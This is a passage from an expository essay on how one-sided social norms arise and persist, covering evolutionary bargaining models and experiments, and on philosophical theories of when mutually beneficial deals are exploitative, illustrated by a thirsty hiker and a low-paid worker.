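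Upper age limits are harder to defend. Massachusetts required uniformed state police officers to retire at 50. Robert Murgia had passed a rigorous medical examination four months before his fiftieth birthday, and nobody disputed that he could still do the job. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the rule, because fitness generally declines with age and a state may use an imperfect measure of it. The Court noted that old age is a stage "each of us will reach" if we live long enough. Three years later it upheld compulsory retirement at 60 for US diplomats.

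The comparison with taking turns only partly fits. Murgia had probably benefited from the rule as a young officer, when the retirement of older men opened up jobs and promotions, but he could never benefit from it again. The saving was also doubtful, since the state already examined its officers every year from the age of 40. However, a medical witness testified that estimating one person's risk of heart failure would take several detailed studies.

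The Court also claimed that older people had not suffered unique disadvantages because of false stereotypes. The legal scholar Kenneth Karst (1986), in an encyclopedia entry on *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia*, called this a "breathtaking inaccuracy". If Karst is right, forced retirement may be one of several burdens that fall on the same people, which would make it more like the rule in *Frontiero*. The justices said they were not deciding whether the law was wise or whether a more humane system was possible.

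The officers did at least receive pensions, which work like the payment of 1 at the junction. The pensions also gave the state a reason to be careful about where it set the retirement age. In 1938 the head of public safety asked for power to retire officers at 45. A state commission did not think that age unreasonable for the job, and declined to recommend the proposal only because of the cost of the pensions.

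## How one-sided norms arise and why people go along with them

Many one-sided norms are older than the arguments people give for them. Nobody had to persuade the woman who always takes the minutes that the job should be hers, and the idea that men should look after estates existed before Idaho's lawmakers put it into law. People often treat a norm's long survival, or nearly everyone's compliance with it, as a sign that it is fair. Whether they are right depends on how such norms arise and what keeps them going.

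### Norms that protect an advantage

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described "norms of partiality", which keep an unequal status quo in place. Suppose a landowner gets 6 from each harvest and a tenant gets 4, and neither gets anything if the tenant leaves. The tenant would lose by leaving, but leaving would also close the gap between them, so a tenant who minds the gap enough can threaten to leave. A landowner who believes the threat would rather give up 1 than lose 6. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, sees the same reasoning behind much of black South Africans' support for international sanctions.

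*Where Do Norms Come From?* (Sunstein, 2016) describes the responses Ullmann-Margalit considered for the landowner, including using force, sharing some of the benefits, hiding the advantage and persuading the tenant that things used to be worse. She thought that a norm worked best. If the tenant comes to believe that it would be wrong to upset the arrangement, the landowner has less need to deter the tenant with penalties. A norm also seems impersonal. A rule against trespass applies to everyone, so it is easy to overlook that it mostly protects people with land.

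Sunstein finds her main examples, trespass and inheritance, weak. Law protects property at least as much as social norms do, and everyone may gain from a rule that stops people from taking each other's things. This is a good reason to deny that property is *only* a norm of partiality. But a rule can solve a shared problem and still favour one side, as the rule at the junction does. A rule against theft protects both the tenant's hens and the landowner's estate, but the landowner has more to protect.

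Piper raises a harder problem, which is that Ullmann-Margalit never explained how norms of partiality arise. Ullmann-Margalit said that they serve the favoured side, but denied that this side consciously creates them for that purpose, and she offered no other account. Sunstein suggests dropping the claim about origins and speaking only of what norms do. That would be safer, but it would leave the main question unanswered, because a norm's usefulness to one side does not by itself explain why the norm exists.

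Since the 1990s, philosophers and economists have built simple models to explain how one-sided norms arise. In these models, one side can end up with more even though nobody planned it and the two sides started out alike.

### Why equal division spreads in a single population

Most of the models use the Nash demand game, which works like the earlier game about a bottle of wine. Two people each demand a share of something worth 10, and each gets what they demanded if the demands add up to 10 or less. Otherwise each gets a disagreement payoff, usually 0. The rules of the game alone are no reason to expect a split of 5 and 5 rather than 7 and 3.

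The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1996) asked what would happen if a population played this game repeatedly and people copied those who did well. O'Connor's lecture *Dynamics of Inequity* illustrates this with a population in which 20% of people demand 4, 50% demand 5 and 30% demand 6. Those who demand 4 always get it. Those who demand 5 succeed unless they meet someone who demands 6, so they average 3.5. Those who demand 6 succeed only against the 20% who demand 4, so they average 1.2.

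The average payoff is 2.91, so people copy the first two strategies and abandon the third. If each strategy spreads in proportion to its payoff, only about 12% still demand 6 in the next round. Demanding 5 now succeeds often enough to earn 4.4 on average, the most of any strategy. Soon nearly everyone demands 5.

A population doesn't always reach equal division. If the possible demands are 3, 5 and 7, it can get stuck with 43% of people demanding 3 and 57% demanding 7. Both groups then average 3, so neither has a reason to copy the other, and anyone who demands 5 averages only 2.1. This outcome is wasteful because two people who both demand 7 get nothing, and two who both demand 3 leave 4 of the 10 unclaimed. Under equal division, everyone gets 5.

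Equal division is the only efficient arrangement in which everyone does the same thing, so two strangers can use it without deciding who gets more. A rule that gives 7 to one person and 3 to the other doesn't help them if they can't tell which of them should get the 7.

### What labels change

A visible label lets people coordinate on an unequal split. Suppose that half the population is green and half is yellow, and that people can make different demands of the two colours. When a yellow and a green divide 10 units, the rule "yellows get 7 and greens get 3" wastes nothing. Once everyone follows this rule, a green who asks a yellow for 5 gets nothing, because their demands total more than 10, and a yellow who asks a green for 5 gives up 2. The opposite rule is just as stable, and so is equal division between the colours.

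Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated people labelled yellow or green who remember what their recent opponents demanded. Each person usually makes the demand that would have done best against those opponents, and occasionally makes one at random. If yellows happen to demand a lot in a few meetings, greens can come to expect high demands from them. The greens then ask for less, which teaches the yellows to keep demanding a lot.

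O'Connor notes that two groups in this model reach equal division more often than either unequal rule. Equal division is also the most stable outcome in the long run, but reaching it can take a very long time. Even with ten people in an undivided population, moving from a quarrelsome state to equal division took more than 100,000 rounds on average when each person remembered 13 meetings, and about a million when each remembered 18. The time needed to escape a discriminatory norm also grows exponentially with memory and population size. Axtell and colleagues point out that no human society has a million interactions per person, so a norm that would eventually collapse may last longer than anyone who lives under it.

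### Dividing the work as well as the reward

An unequal share may be fair if one side did more of the work. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) therefore adds an earlier stage in which the two people decide how much work to do. Each chooses to shirk, work or toil, which leaves them free time worth 6, 5 or 4 respectively. The project fails if both shirk, or if one shirks and the other works. Otherwise it produces 10, and each person demands 4, 5 or 6 of it. If the demands total more than 10, each person gets only their free time.

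This gives each person nine strategies, such as "toil and demand 4". In every round, members of one group meet random members of the other. The two groups differ only in their labels. People who did worse than their group's average tend to copy members who did better, and they copy the most successful strategies most often. Cochran and O'Connor ran this process from a very large number of random starting points, and every run ended in one of five kinds of convention.

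They then let people's demands depend on how much work the other person had done. Finally, they tried small groups of people who had memories, as in Axtell and colleagues' model, and who could also take the other person's work into account. The table shows how often each convention emerged. The results for this last case are for groups of ten people with ten memories.

| Convention between the groups | Total payoff to each side | Copying, fixed demands | Copying, demands depend on work | Memory, demands depend on work |
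|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal work, equal reward | 10 and 10 | 20.0% | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| One side works more and gets more | 10 and 10 | 11.4% | 3.0% | 17.1% |
| Equal work, unequal reward | 11 and 9 | 16.6% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| One side works more, equal reward | 11 and 9 | 33.4% | 46.2% | 22.0% |
| One side works more and gets less | 12 and 8 | 18.6% | 5.8% | 3.6% |

Only the first two conventions are equitable, in that they reward equal contributions equally. With fixed demands, about 31% of runs ended in one of them. When demands could depend on work, 56% of runs still ended inequitably. In another 9%, some members of one group worked harder than others, and the other group let the harder workers have more, which is closer to equity. The memory version did slightly better, with 51% of runs ending equitably.

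People can see who did the work, yet they reward it less often than one might expect. Cochran and O'Connor explain that when people divide the 10, they only need some way to make their demands fit together, which either past work or group labels can provide. If everyone expects greens to settle for 5, a green who has worked all week and asks for 6 gets nothing.

The figure of 31% is close to what chance would produce. The game has nine equilibria if we count separately the versions that favour each group, and three of them are equitable, so picking one at random would give an equitable outcome 33% of the time. When the population has labels, then, the learning process has little bias towards either equity or inequity. Without labels, it is biased towards equity, and everyone ends up doing equal work for equal reward in 60% of runs.

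The result also holds up reasonably well when the payoffs change. Equity became more common as the joint product became more valuable, but it stayed at or below 44% in every variation on the version with fixed demands.

### How power slows learning

The groups in these models start out equal. *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor 2016) examines what happens when one group has a better disagreement point, meaning that it gets more if bargaining fails. The agents in the evolutionary models don't reason like Nash's rational bargainers, but the stronger group still tends to do better because its members are slower to learn to make modest demands.

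Suppose the people on the other side are equally likely to demand 4, 5 or 6. Someone who gets nothing when talks fail averages 4 by demanding 4, 3.3 by demanding 5 and 2 by demanding 6, so they quickly learn to demand 4. Someone who gets 3 when talks fail averages 4, 4.3 and 4 from the same demands, so they have little to gain from changing their demand and no reason to lower it. By the time the weaker group has learned to demand 4, the stronger group does best by demanding 6.

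Accidents can still leave the stronger group with less. But O'Connor describes a further model in which a group that gains from earlier bargains has more to fall back on if later ones fail, and one group always ends up with a lasting advantage. In other simulations, a few powerful individuals are enough to benefit their whole group, because people who have learned to give way to them also give way to the group's other members. If a few husbands are violent, for example, women may learn to expect less from husbands in general.

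### Why small groups often lose out

Group size can have a similar effect even when nobody has more power. In a village of 90 greens and 10 yellows where people meet at random, a yellow meets a green in about nine of every ten encounters, while a green meets a yellow in only about one of every ten. The yellows therefore learn how to deal with greens much faster than the greens learn how to deal with yellows. A low demand is the safe choice against someone unpredictable, so the yellows tend to settle on low demands first. The greens gradually learn that they can ask yellows for more.

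In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner (2017) called this the cultural Red King effect. The name comes from biology, where a slowly evolving species can sometimes gain more from a partnership than its faster-evolving partner.

Fast learning can also be an advantage. If high demands bring better results at first, the minority quickly learns to make them and the majority learns to give in. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling*, found that majorities gain when conflict does a lot of harm to those involved, and minorities gain when it does little. O'Connor thinks minorities will usually lose in practice, because disadvantaged groups can't safely take risks and so move to low demands even faster.

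Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people in 14 sessions. They split each session's players into a group of six and a group of two, without telling anyone that there were groups. In each of 100 rounds, both members of the small group played against random members of the large one, so people in the large group played only about 33 rounds each. Each player chose 4 or 6, and both got nothing if both chose 6. Everyone received $7 plus their average winnings from five rounds picked at random.

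In the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the small group chose it 69% of the time and the large group 50%. If group size had no effect, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would arise about 4% of the time. But the results varied widely between sessions, and the small group was the more modest in only nine of the 14. An experiment of this size would also miss a real effect of this strength about four times in ten. Mohseni and colleagues reasonably call the result suggestive.

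The experimenters also left out the option of demanding 5 because, as O'Connor notes, people who play the full demand game in experiments almost always choose the equal split. The experiment therefore shows that group size may influence which unequal rule people adopt, but not that it would lead them to abandon equal division.

### What the models leave out

The models can show how a norm could arise, but not that any actual norm arose that way. The conditions they require are common, since people need only notice categories, treat members of different categories differently and learn from experience. But in real history there are usually more direct causes. O'Connor says the models do not capture colonial conquest, where one side enslaved or killed the other. Group size also doesn't explain apartheid, under which a white minority ruled a black majority.

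The results also depend on how people learn. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, changed the learning rule in the game used by Axtell and colleagues. In this version, people keep a running score of what each demand has earned them and are more likely to repeat demands with high scores. When the two groups started without bias, neither came to dominate the other, but if a group was already inclined to demand more, the bias grew and became permanent.

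Weisbuch concludes that learning preserves discrimination but doesn't create it, and adds that wars and invasions often do. The models are therefore much better at explaining why one-sided norms last than how they begin. Even Cochran and O'Connor's simulation runs rarely began in perfect balance, because a random starting point usually leans slightly towards one side.

The models also leave out morality. Cochran and O'Connor call their outcomes conventions because no agent in the model believes that anyone *ought* to comply. O'Connor argues in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) that evolutionary models in general explain behaviour but do not settle which feelings or beliefs produce it. A green who asks for 3 might be frightened, resigned or convinced that yellows deserve more, and the model would be the same in each case.

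### Accepting a smaller share

Sunstein suggests two reasons why people who do badly under a norm may not object to it. Some come to prefer their position, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. The historian Gordon Wood wrote of ordinary people in colonial America who walked while gentlefolk rode, and who seldom showed much desire to change places. Others dislike the norm but say nothing because they fear the consequences of objecting, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. The two can look identical from the outside, and the people Wood described may have included many of both.

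Experiments can separate some of these motives. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe, Keith Shachat and Vernon Smith (1994) used both games to study whether people behave differently when they have earned the stronger position.

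In the ultimatum game, proposers chosen by chance to divide $10 offered about 44% on average. In another version, the people who scored best on a general knowledge quiz became proposers, and the instructions described the division as a sale in which the proposer named the price. The average offer fell to about 31%, partly because of the language of buying and selling, and responders still accepted most offers. When Hoffman, McCabe and Smith later raised the stakes to $100, the same two changes lowered the average offer from 44% to 28%.

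These results suggest that a quiz is enough to make both sides accept an unequal division. However, Elif Demiral and Johanna Mollerstrom (2020) could not reproduce the effect of earning the role in the ultimatum game. In three experiments with more than 1,250 people in total, proposers who had earned their role did not offer less.

The evidence from dictator games is stronger. Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002) found that fewer than a fifth of dictators kept everything when the experimenters handed them the money. When dictators had earned it by answering test questions, at least 70% kept everything, and about 95% did so when not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. Even when dictators had not earned the money, anonymity led about two-thirds of them to give nothing in the experiments by Hoffman and colleagues.

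The experiments show more about the favoured side than about the disfavoured one. People who have earned something feel entitled to keep it if nobody can refuse them. It is much less clear that the other party will accept less because the first one did well in a quiz. Dictators who give only when somebody might be watching are following other people's expectations, which fits Bicchieri's account of norms better than it fits a sincere belief in sharing.

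### Fairness from where one stands

The two sides may also honestly disagree about what is fair. David Messick and Keith Sentis (1979) asked people to imagine that one person had worked seven hours and received $25, and that another had worked ten hours. Those who imagined having worked seven hours thought the other person should get about $30, while those who imagined having worked ten thought they themselves should get about $35. Each group leaned towards a reasonable principle that benefited it, equal pay for the first and equal pay per hour for the second.

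Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied how this affects bargaining. They gave pairs of people the same documents from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was claiming $100,000 from a driver. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they negotiated for smaller sums of real money, with delays costing them both. Before negotiating, each privately wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. In the first of these studies, the motorcyclists' guesses were still about $14,500 higher than the drivers' on average, and their fair settlements were about $17,700 higher.

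When people knew their roles before they read the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their roles had evidently led the two sides to weigh the same facts differently as they read. In a later experiment, people who had to list the weaknesses of their own case failed to settle 4% of the time, compared with 35% for those who did not.

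Real negotiators do something similar. Babcock, Loewenstein and Wang asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to theirs. Average salaries were about 2.4% higher in the districts the unions named than in the districts the boards named, and strikes were more likely where this gap was larger. Both sides accepted the norm that teachers should earn what similar teachers earn, but they disagreed about which teachers were similar.

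The favoured side's sincere belief that a norm is fair is therefore weak evidence that it is. The disfavoured side's grievance is also weak evidence that the norm is unfair, since the motorcyclists were as biased as the drivers. People who judge a rule before they know which side they will be on are probably a better guide.

### Why a stable norm need not be fair

If yellows get 7 and greens get 3, the fact that nobody is trying to change the arrangement doesn't show that it suits everyone. Like convenience at the junction, stability is no reason to prefer this rule to its opposite, which would have been just as stable. Each green gains by complying, but only because of what the yellows already demand, and the greens would object to those demands.

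The same caution applies to equal division. Skyrms explains that people in an undivided population may come to share equally because equal shares avoid waste. Avoiding waste counts in favour of equal division, but it is hardly the main reason to think it fair. A norm that arose by accident may have a good justification that nobody thought of at the time, and an unequal norm may have none.

These results are more awkward for people who judge a distribution by how it came about. The philosopher Robert Nozick held in 1974 that a distribution is just if people acquired their property justly and then exchanged it justly. Mohseni and colleagues argue that the bargains in their models seem to meet this standard, since the two parties produce something together, divide it by agreement, and are both better off than if they had not met. Yet a whole group can end up with less for no reason except its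 size. A follower of Nozick could say that this result is still just, but could not then also hold that race and sex should have no important effect on what people get.

The models also show why people might comply with a rule they think is unjust. Suppose some greens begin to demand 5 from yellows. Yellows do better to keep demanding 7 than to switch to 5 as long as fewer than two-sevenths of the greens (about 29%) have joined. Until the yellows give way, every green who joins gets 0 instead of 3. O'Connor thinks this helps explain why moral education alone may achieve little, and why change so often requires protest and places where the losing side can meet and plan. Even if all the greens want to demand 5, they may keep demanding 3 because none of them knows how many others would join.

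## When an arrangement that benefits both sides is exploitative

A green who gets 3 out of 10 from a yellow has agreed to the split and is better off than with nothing. Many people would still say that the yellows exploit the greens, meaning that they take unfair advantage of them. Taking advantage is not always unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence. Philosophers disagree mainly about what makes some cases unfair.

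The exploiter also has to gain something. Senior doctors who insult medical students abuse them but usually gain nothing from it. A hospital that works its junior doctors for long hours at low pay may be exploiting them, because the hospital or its patients benefit.

Some exploitation, such as slavery, leaves its victims worse off than before. The wrong is easy to identify because such exploitation nearly always involves force or fraud. It is harder to identify when both sides gain and both agree.

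Two such cases are useful for testing theories of exploitation. In the first, a hiker lost in the desert will die without water, and a passer-by with water to spare sells her a bottle for $1,000. In the second, a worker's labour brings an employer $10 an hour. The worker has no other options and would accept $2 an hour, just enough to live on, and the employer pays $3.

Both the hiker and the worker do better than they would with no deal. But if a fair price for the water is $10, the hiker overpays by $990, and if a fair wage is $6 an hour, the worker is underpaid by $3 an hour. In that sense, the exploiter gains at the victim's expense even when both gain.

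The background rules can also be unfair. Karl Marx thought that capitalism as a whole exploits workers, because those who own no land or machines must sell their labour to those who do. Some feminists say something similar about traditional marriage. Rules like these make some people vulnerable, but it is usually other people who profit from that vulnerability.

### An equal split

On one natural view, a deal is fair when the two sides share the surplus equally. The worker's hour creates a surplus of $8, the difference between the $10 it brings in and the $2 minimum the worker would accept. At a wage of $3, the employer gets $7 of the surplus and the worker gets $1. An equal split would require a wage of $6, which Nash's rule also gives if both sides value each dollar equally.

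The hiker's case is very different. Suppose she values her life at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller. The surplus is then about $1 million, and at a price of $1,000 she keeps 99.9% of it. If exploitation means taking too much of the surplus, the hiker is exploiting the seller, and a fair price would be about $500,000.

The $1 million only measures how desperate she is, but the lowest wage the worker would accept also depends on desperation. If the worker were more desperate and would accept $1, the surplus would be $9 and an equal split would give a wage of $5.50 instead of $6. A test that lowers the fair wage when the worker's need is greater can't be a good test of whether someone has taken advantage of that need.

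### Basic needs

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that when we deal with people who lack necessities, we should respond to them as human beings who need help. On their view, an exploiter sees only a chance to profit, and makes the deal without ensuring that it meets the other person's basic needs.

This explains why low pay for a poor worker seems so much worse than low pay for a wealthy consultant. Whether the $3 wage is wrong on this view depends on what people need. The worker can survive on $3, but probably can't afford a doctor.

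The hiker's case is again a problem for the theory, because the water meets her most urgent need. If she is well off, she can pay $1,000 and still meet her other needs, so the theory seems to give no reason to object to the price. Its defenders could object that the seller treats her thirst as a business opportunity, but a shop that sells cold drinks at the usual price on a hot day does the same without exploiting anyone.

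The encyclopedia gives two counterexamples to the theory. Someone can buy a rich person's yacht for an unfairly low price even though neither of them needs anything, and two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs. The theory also gives us no way to work out what to pay a poor stallholder for an apple, because the stallholder's needs for a day or a year have no obvious connection with the price of one apple.

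### The competitive price

In 1661 John Locke discussed a merchant who sends one ship of corn to a town close to famine and another to a town with plenty. Locke thought the merchant could fairly charge the higher market price in the hungry town, provided people there could afford it, but that a seller who normally asked £100 for an anchor could not fairly ask £5,000 from the captain of a ship in distress.

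Alan Wertheimer similarly held in 1996 that a fair price is what the goods would fetch in a competitive market where nobody could profit from another person's ignorance or desperation. Richard illustrates this in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* with a driver stuck in a snowstorm who would pay up to 100 for a tow. A greedy rescuer could charge 100. If a second rescuer arrives and both would do the job for 50, competition brings the price down to 50.

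Wertheimer's theory explains the hiker's case well. Competition from a second water seller would lower the price until it barely covered the trouble of carrying the bottle, so $1,000 is far too much, however highly she values her life.

The worker's wage as described is also exploitative under this theory. A rival employer could offer $4 and still make $6 an hour, so the wage would not stay at $3 for long if employers had to compete. But suppose competition between firms has driven down the price of what the worker makes, and an hour's labour now brings in only $3.20. A wage of $3 may then be the competitive one, and so not exploitative under the theory, even if the worker is just as poor as before. Richard points out that most wages people call exploitative are paid in competitive markets. Wertheimer said that a competitive price might not be just, all things considered.

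The theory may also condemn too much. Someone who forgets to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich than they otherwise would, and the seller who benefits has done nothing wrong. The case seems different if somebody stole the lunch, or if the customer is starving. Both the amount of pressure on a person and its source matter.

### Past injustice

Hillel Steiner argues that a deal is exploitative when an earlier injustice causes one side to gain more from it, and the other less, than they otherwise would have. If the worker accepts $3 because landowners drove the worker's family off its farm, the employer exploits the worker, even if the employer had no part in the eviction. On Steiner's view, there is no exploitation if the worker merely has few skills that anyone wants, however much the employer could afford to pay.

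Suppose, though, that the hiker is lost because she planned badly. Nobody has wronged her, so on Steiner's view even a seller who charged her everything she owned would not be exploiting her. Matt Zwolinski thinks this is plainly wrong. He adds that profiting from injustice isn't always exploitation, since a builder may charge the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down.

One answer is that refusing to save a dying person is unjust, so the injustice lies in the seller's threat to walk away. This gives the right result for the hiker, but it makes how she got lost irrelevant. Another answer is that a duty to help careless people cheaply would encourage carelessness. That may justify charging her somewhat more than a hiker whose water was stolen, but it hardly justifies charging her everything she owns.

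John Roemer defined exploitation in terms of who owns what. In his account, the rest of society exploits a group if the group would be better off withdrawing with a certain share of society's assets, the rest would then be worse off, and the rest dominates the group. He later added that the rest must also be worse off if the group withdrew with only what it already owns.

Whether a group counts as exploited under Roemer's test depends on which assets it would take if it left. Suppose workers earn $3 an hour, but would make $2 if they left with only their own labour and $7 if they also took an equal share of the land and machines. They are better off than they would be with only their labour, so they are not in the position of medieval serfs, who could have farmed their own plots without paying a lord. But they would do much better with an equal share, and their employers would lose the profit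 they now make. Roemer called this capitalist exploitation. His test makes clear that people who disagree about it are often disagreeing about whether everyone has a claim to an equal share of productive property.

The test was designed for classes and works badly in the hiker's case. Suppose she has $100,000 and the seller has only two bottles of water. If they split everything equally, each would have $50,000 and one bottle. The seller would be far better off than with the $1,000, and the hiker would be worse off. Without the condition about domination, we would have to conclude that she exploits him. Will Kymlicka objects that this condition has no connection with the unequal property that was supposed to explain the wrong, and Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of domination.

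### Domination

Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment. On his account, A dominates B by getting B to treat A's power over B as a reason to do what A wants. The seller controls the only water and the employer controls the only job, so both are probably exploiters. It doesn't matter how the hiker got lost or how the worker became poor.

Richard Arneson replies that people often profit from such power without doing anything wrong. A sandwich seller has something a hungry customer needs, but if the price is fair, the customer seems to have no complaint. A seller who asked the hiker for $2 would have as much power over her as one who asked for $1,000, yet most people would thank the $2 seller for stopping. Domination helps explain how exploiters get their way, but we still need an idea of a fair price to know when they have taken too much.

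| What makes a deal unfair | The hiker who pays $1,000 | The worker who gets $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal shares of the surplus | The hiker exploits the seller | Exploitation; a fair wage is $6 |
| Profit without meeting basic needs (Sample, Snyder) | No exploitation if she can spare the money | Exploitation if people need more than bare survival |
| A price that competition would not allow (Wertheimer) | Exploitation | Exploitation, unless $3 is the competitive wage |
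| Gain from an earlier injustice (Steiner) | No exploitation if nobody wronged her | Exploitation only if injustice explains the low wage |
| Gain from unequal property (Roemer) | Depends on who is richer and on domination | Exploitation if an equal share of assets would leave workers better off and employers dominate them |
| Enrichment through domination (Vrousalis) | Exploitation | Exploitation |

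No account gives a convincing answer in every case. Judging a deal by the competitive price works best in a single emergency, where the problem is that only one seller happens to be there. It works worst when a whole class of people is poor, and questions about property and past injustice are then hard to avoid.

The encyclopedia also reports Benjamin Ferguson's view that unfairness alone does not make an arrangement exploitative. Most prices are probably a little unfair to someone, and usually neither party knows to whom. He therefore adds that exploiters must believe their gains wrong the other party, or be at fault for not believing it. A slaveholder who sincerely thought slavery natural would still be an exploiter, because the evidence against that belief was in front of him every day.

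### Whether a deal can be wrong if it is better than nothing

The employer's obvious defence is that nobody was obliged to offer the worker a job at all. Wertheimer called this the nonworseness claim, though he did not accept it. Berkey (2016) sets out the argument in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation*. Hiring nobody is permissible. Hiring the worker at $3 benefits the worker, who agrees to it, so it can't be morally worse than hiring nobody. If an option is no worse than a permissible one, it is permissible too. The employer may therefore pay $3 or, by the same reasoning, $2.01.

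The opening premise is false in the hiker's case, because someone with water to spare may not leave a person to die of thirst. The seller therefore can't defend the price by saying he could have walked away. Berkey describes a man who has a dose of medicine that cost him $10 and sells it to a dying woman for 90% of everything she will ever earn. Even people who accept the nonworseness claim can condemn him, because he was obliged to let her have the medicine at a reasonable price.

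Berkey then supposes that ten people need the single dose. The man sells it to one of them on the same terms, and the other nine die. Berkey argues that he wrongs all ten, because he owed it to each person to sell the dose to one of them at a fair price. The nine who died have at least as strong a complaint as the woman he exploited, who survived. If this is right, the victims of exploitation can include people who were never offered the deal.

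Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, implies that employers sometimes have a duty to hire, though most people think they have none. In Horton's example, as Muñoz describes it in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money if he will work in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, which comes to about 63 cents an hour. Bob's labour is worth far more than $1,000 to you, so you could give him shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone serious harm when doing so leaves nobody worse off. On this view, exploiting Bob is wrong, and so is refusing to hire him.

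By this reasoning, the first employer could pay the worker up to $10 without making a loss. If the worker would otherwise suffer serious harm, turning the worker away is no better than paying $3. So firms also do wrong if they could employ very poor people and break even but choose not to. This is demanding, but it never requires anyone to make a loss.

Muñoz objects that breaking even isn't always possible. In Hong Kong, many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave if they lose their job and can't find another within two weeks. The government could hardly work out which terms would leave Hong Kong exactly as well off as it would be with no foreign workers, but the present terms still seem exploitative.

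Faraci (2019) argues in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* that the next premise relies on an ambiguity. "Morally worse" can mean that an act has worse results or that it is more seriously wrong. A job at $3 may well have better results than no job, but it doesn't follow that offering it is less wrong than offering none. That would follow only if results were all that mattered, and fairness might matter too.

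Zwolinski finds it odd that an employer who helps a little should then have a duty to help more. Faraci agrees that this would be strange for charity. It would be absurd to let people give nothing but require anyone who gives a dollar to give a tenth of their income. But employment differs from charity because the employer and the worker produce a surplus of $8 together, and the question of how to share it arises only because they work together.

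One could also accept the weaker claim that if both sides could gain from a deal, at least one possible deal is better than none. Hiring the worker at $6 would then be better than hiring nobody, but hiring at $3 could be worse than hiring nobody, because the employer could have paid $6. The drawback is that an employer who refuses to pay $6 ought then to leave the worker with nothing, which the worker would hardly want.

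Muñoz instead rejects the last step, using another of Horton's examples. Two children are trapped in a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way the building will crush your arms. You are permitted to stay outside, but if you go in, it would be wrong to save only one child. Saving one is surely no worse than saving neither, so a wrong act is sometimes no worse than a permissible one. Muñoz explains that you may stay outside because the rescue would crush your arms, but that this injury does not excuse saving one child when you could have saved both.

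This seems the best reply to the employer, because it is consistent with the worker being better off with the job and does not oblige everyone with money to hire people. Someone may have good reasons to stay out of business altogether, but those are not reasons to pay a worker $3 instead of $6.

### Whether outsiders should stop the deal

Faraci defends what he calls the Reasonable View, that a deal can be wrong even though outsiders ought not to interfere with it. The employer can choose to pay a fair wage, but outsiders may only be able to allow the deal or prevent it, and if they prevented it, the worker would lose the job. Wertheimer drew a related distinction between the moral weight of exploitation, which is how wrong it is, and its moral force, which is what it gives people reason to do about it.

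Outsiders often have more options than that. Suppose the government sets a minimum wage of $6. An employer who makes $10 from an hour's labour still gains $4 and will probably keep the worker on. If the labour brings in only $5, the job will disappear. A limit on the price of water would help the hiker, because the seller is already there and would rather have $10 than nothing. A price limit may do harm after a hurricane, when high prices persuade people to drive in from elsewhere with generators to sell.

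Allen Wood points out that we can also make people less vulnerable to exploitation. A worker with a modest income from the state could turn down $3, so no ban would be needed. A ban alone leaves the worker just as poor, with one fewer option.

### Whether consent makes the deal permissible

On a more radical defence of the employer, the worker's agreement removes the wrong. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, accepts that unfair terms are wrong unless something overrides the wrong, but argues that valid consent does. He gives the example of his old smartwatch, which had a fair price of $75. He could consent to sell it to a neighbour for $75 or to give it to her for free, so it would be strange if he could not consent to sell it to her for $20. Likewise, a worker who may work for a fair wage or volunteer for free can surely agree to work for a wage in between.

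People can also consent to deals that harm them, such as buying cigarettes or lottery tickets. Ferguson argues that if consent can make those permissible, it should be able to do the same for a deal that leaves both sides better off.

But consent has to be valid, and fraud, severe pressure and coercion can all invalidate it. The hiker's consent is invalid because the seller gets it by threatening to abandon her, which he has no right to do. Ferguson thinks the coercion is the main wrong in such cases, because it allows the seller to impose an unfair price. The worker's case is different if the worker understands the terms, has time to think, and faces an employer with no duty to hire. The employer is then entitled to threaten to walk away, so the threat is not coercive, and Ferguson concludes that paying $3 is permissible.

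Faraci had already replied to an earlier version of this defence. Suppose I already owe you $100 and offer you $50, and you take it because you can't make me pay the rest. You haven't given up your right to the other $50. The comparison isn't perfect, since the employer owed the worker nothing before offering the job. But it shows that accepting less doesn't always mean agreeing that less is due.

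The smartwatch example has a similar weakness. Ferguson could have had $75 and chose to be generous, whereas the worker would gladly take more and can't get it. Ferguson considers this difference and says it lies only in the mind of the person who accepts the low price. The buyer may not know whether the seller is being generous, so whether the buyer did wrong would then depend on luck. This is a real difficulty between neighbours but much less of one in a sweatshop, because no employer seriously believes that people sew shirts for $3 an hour out of generosity.

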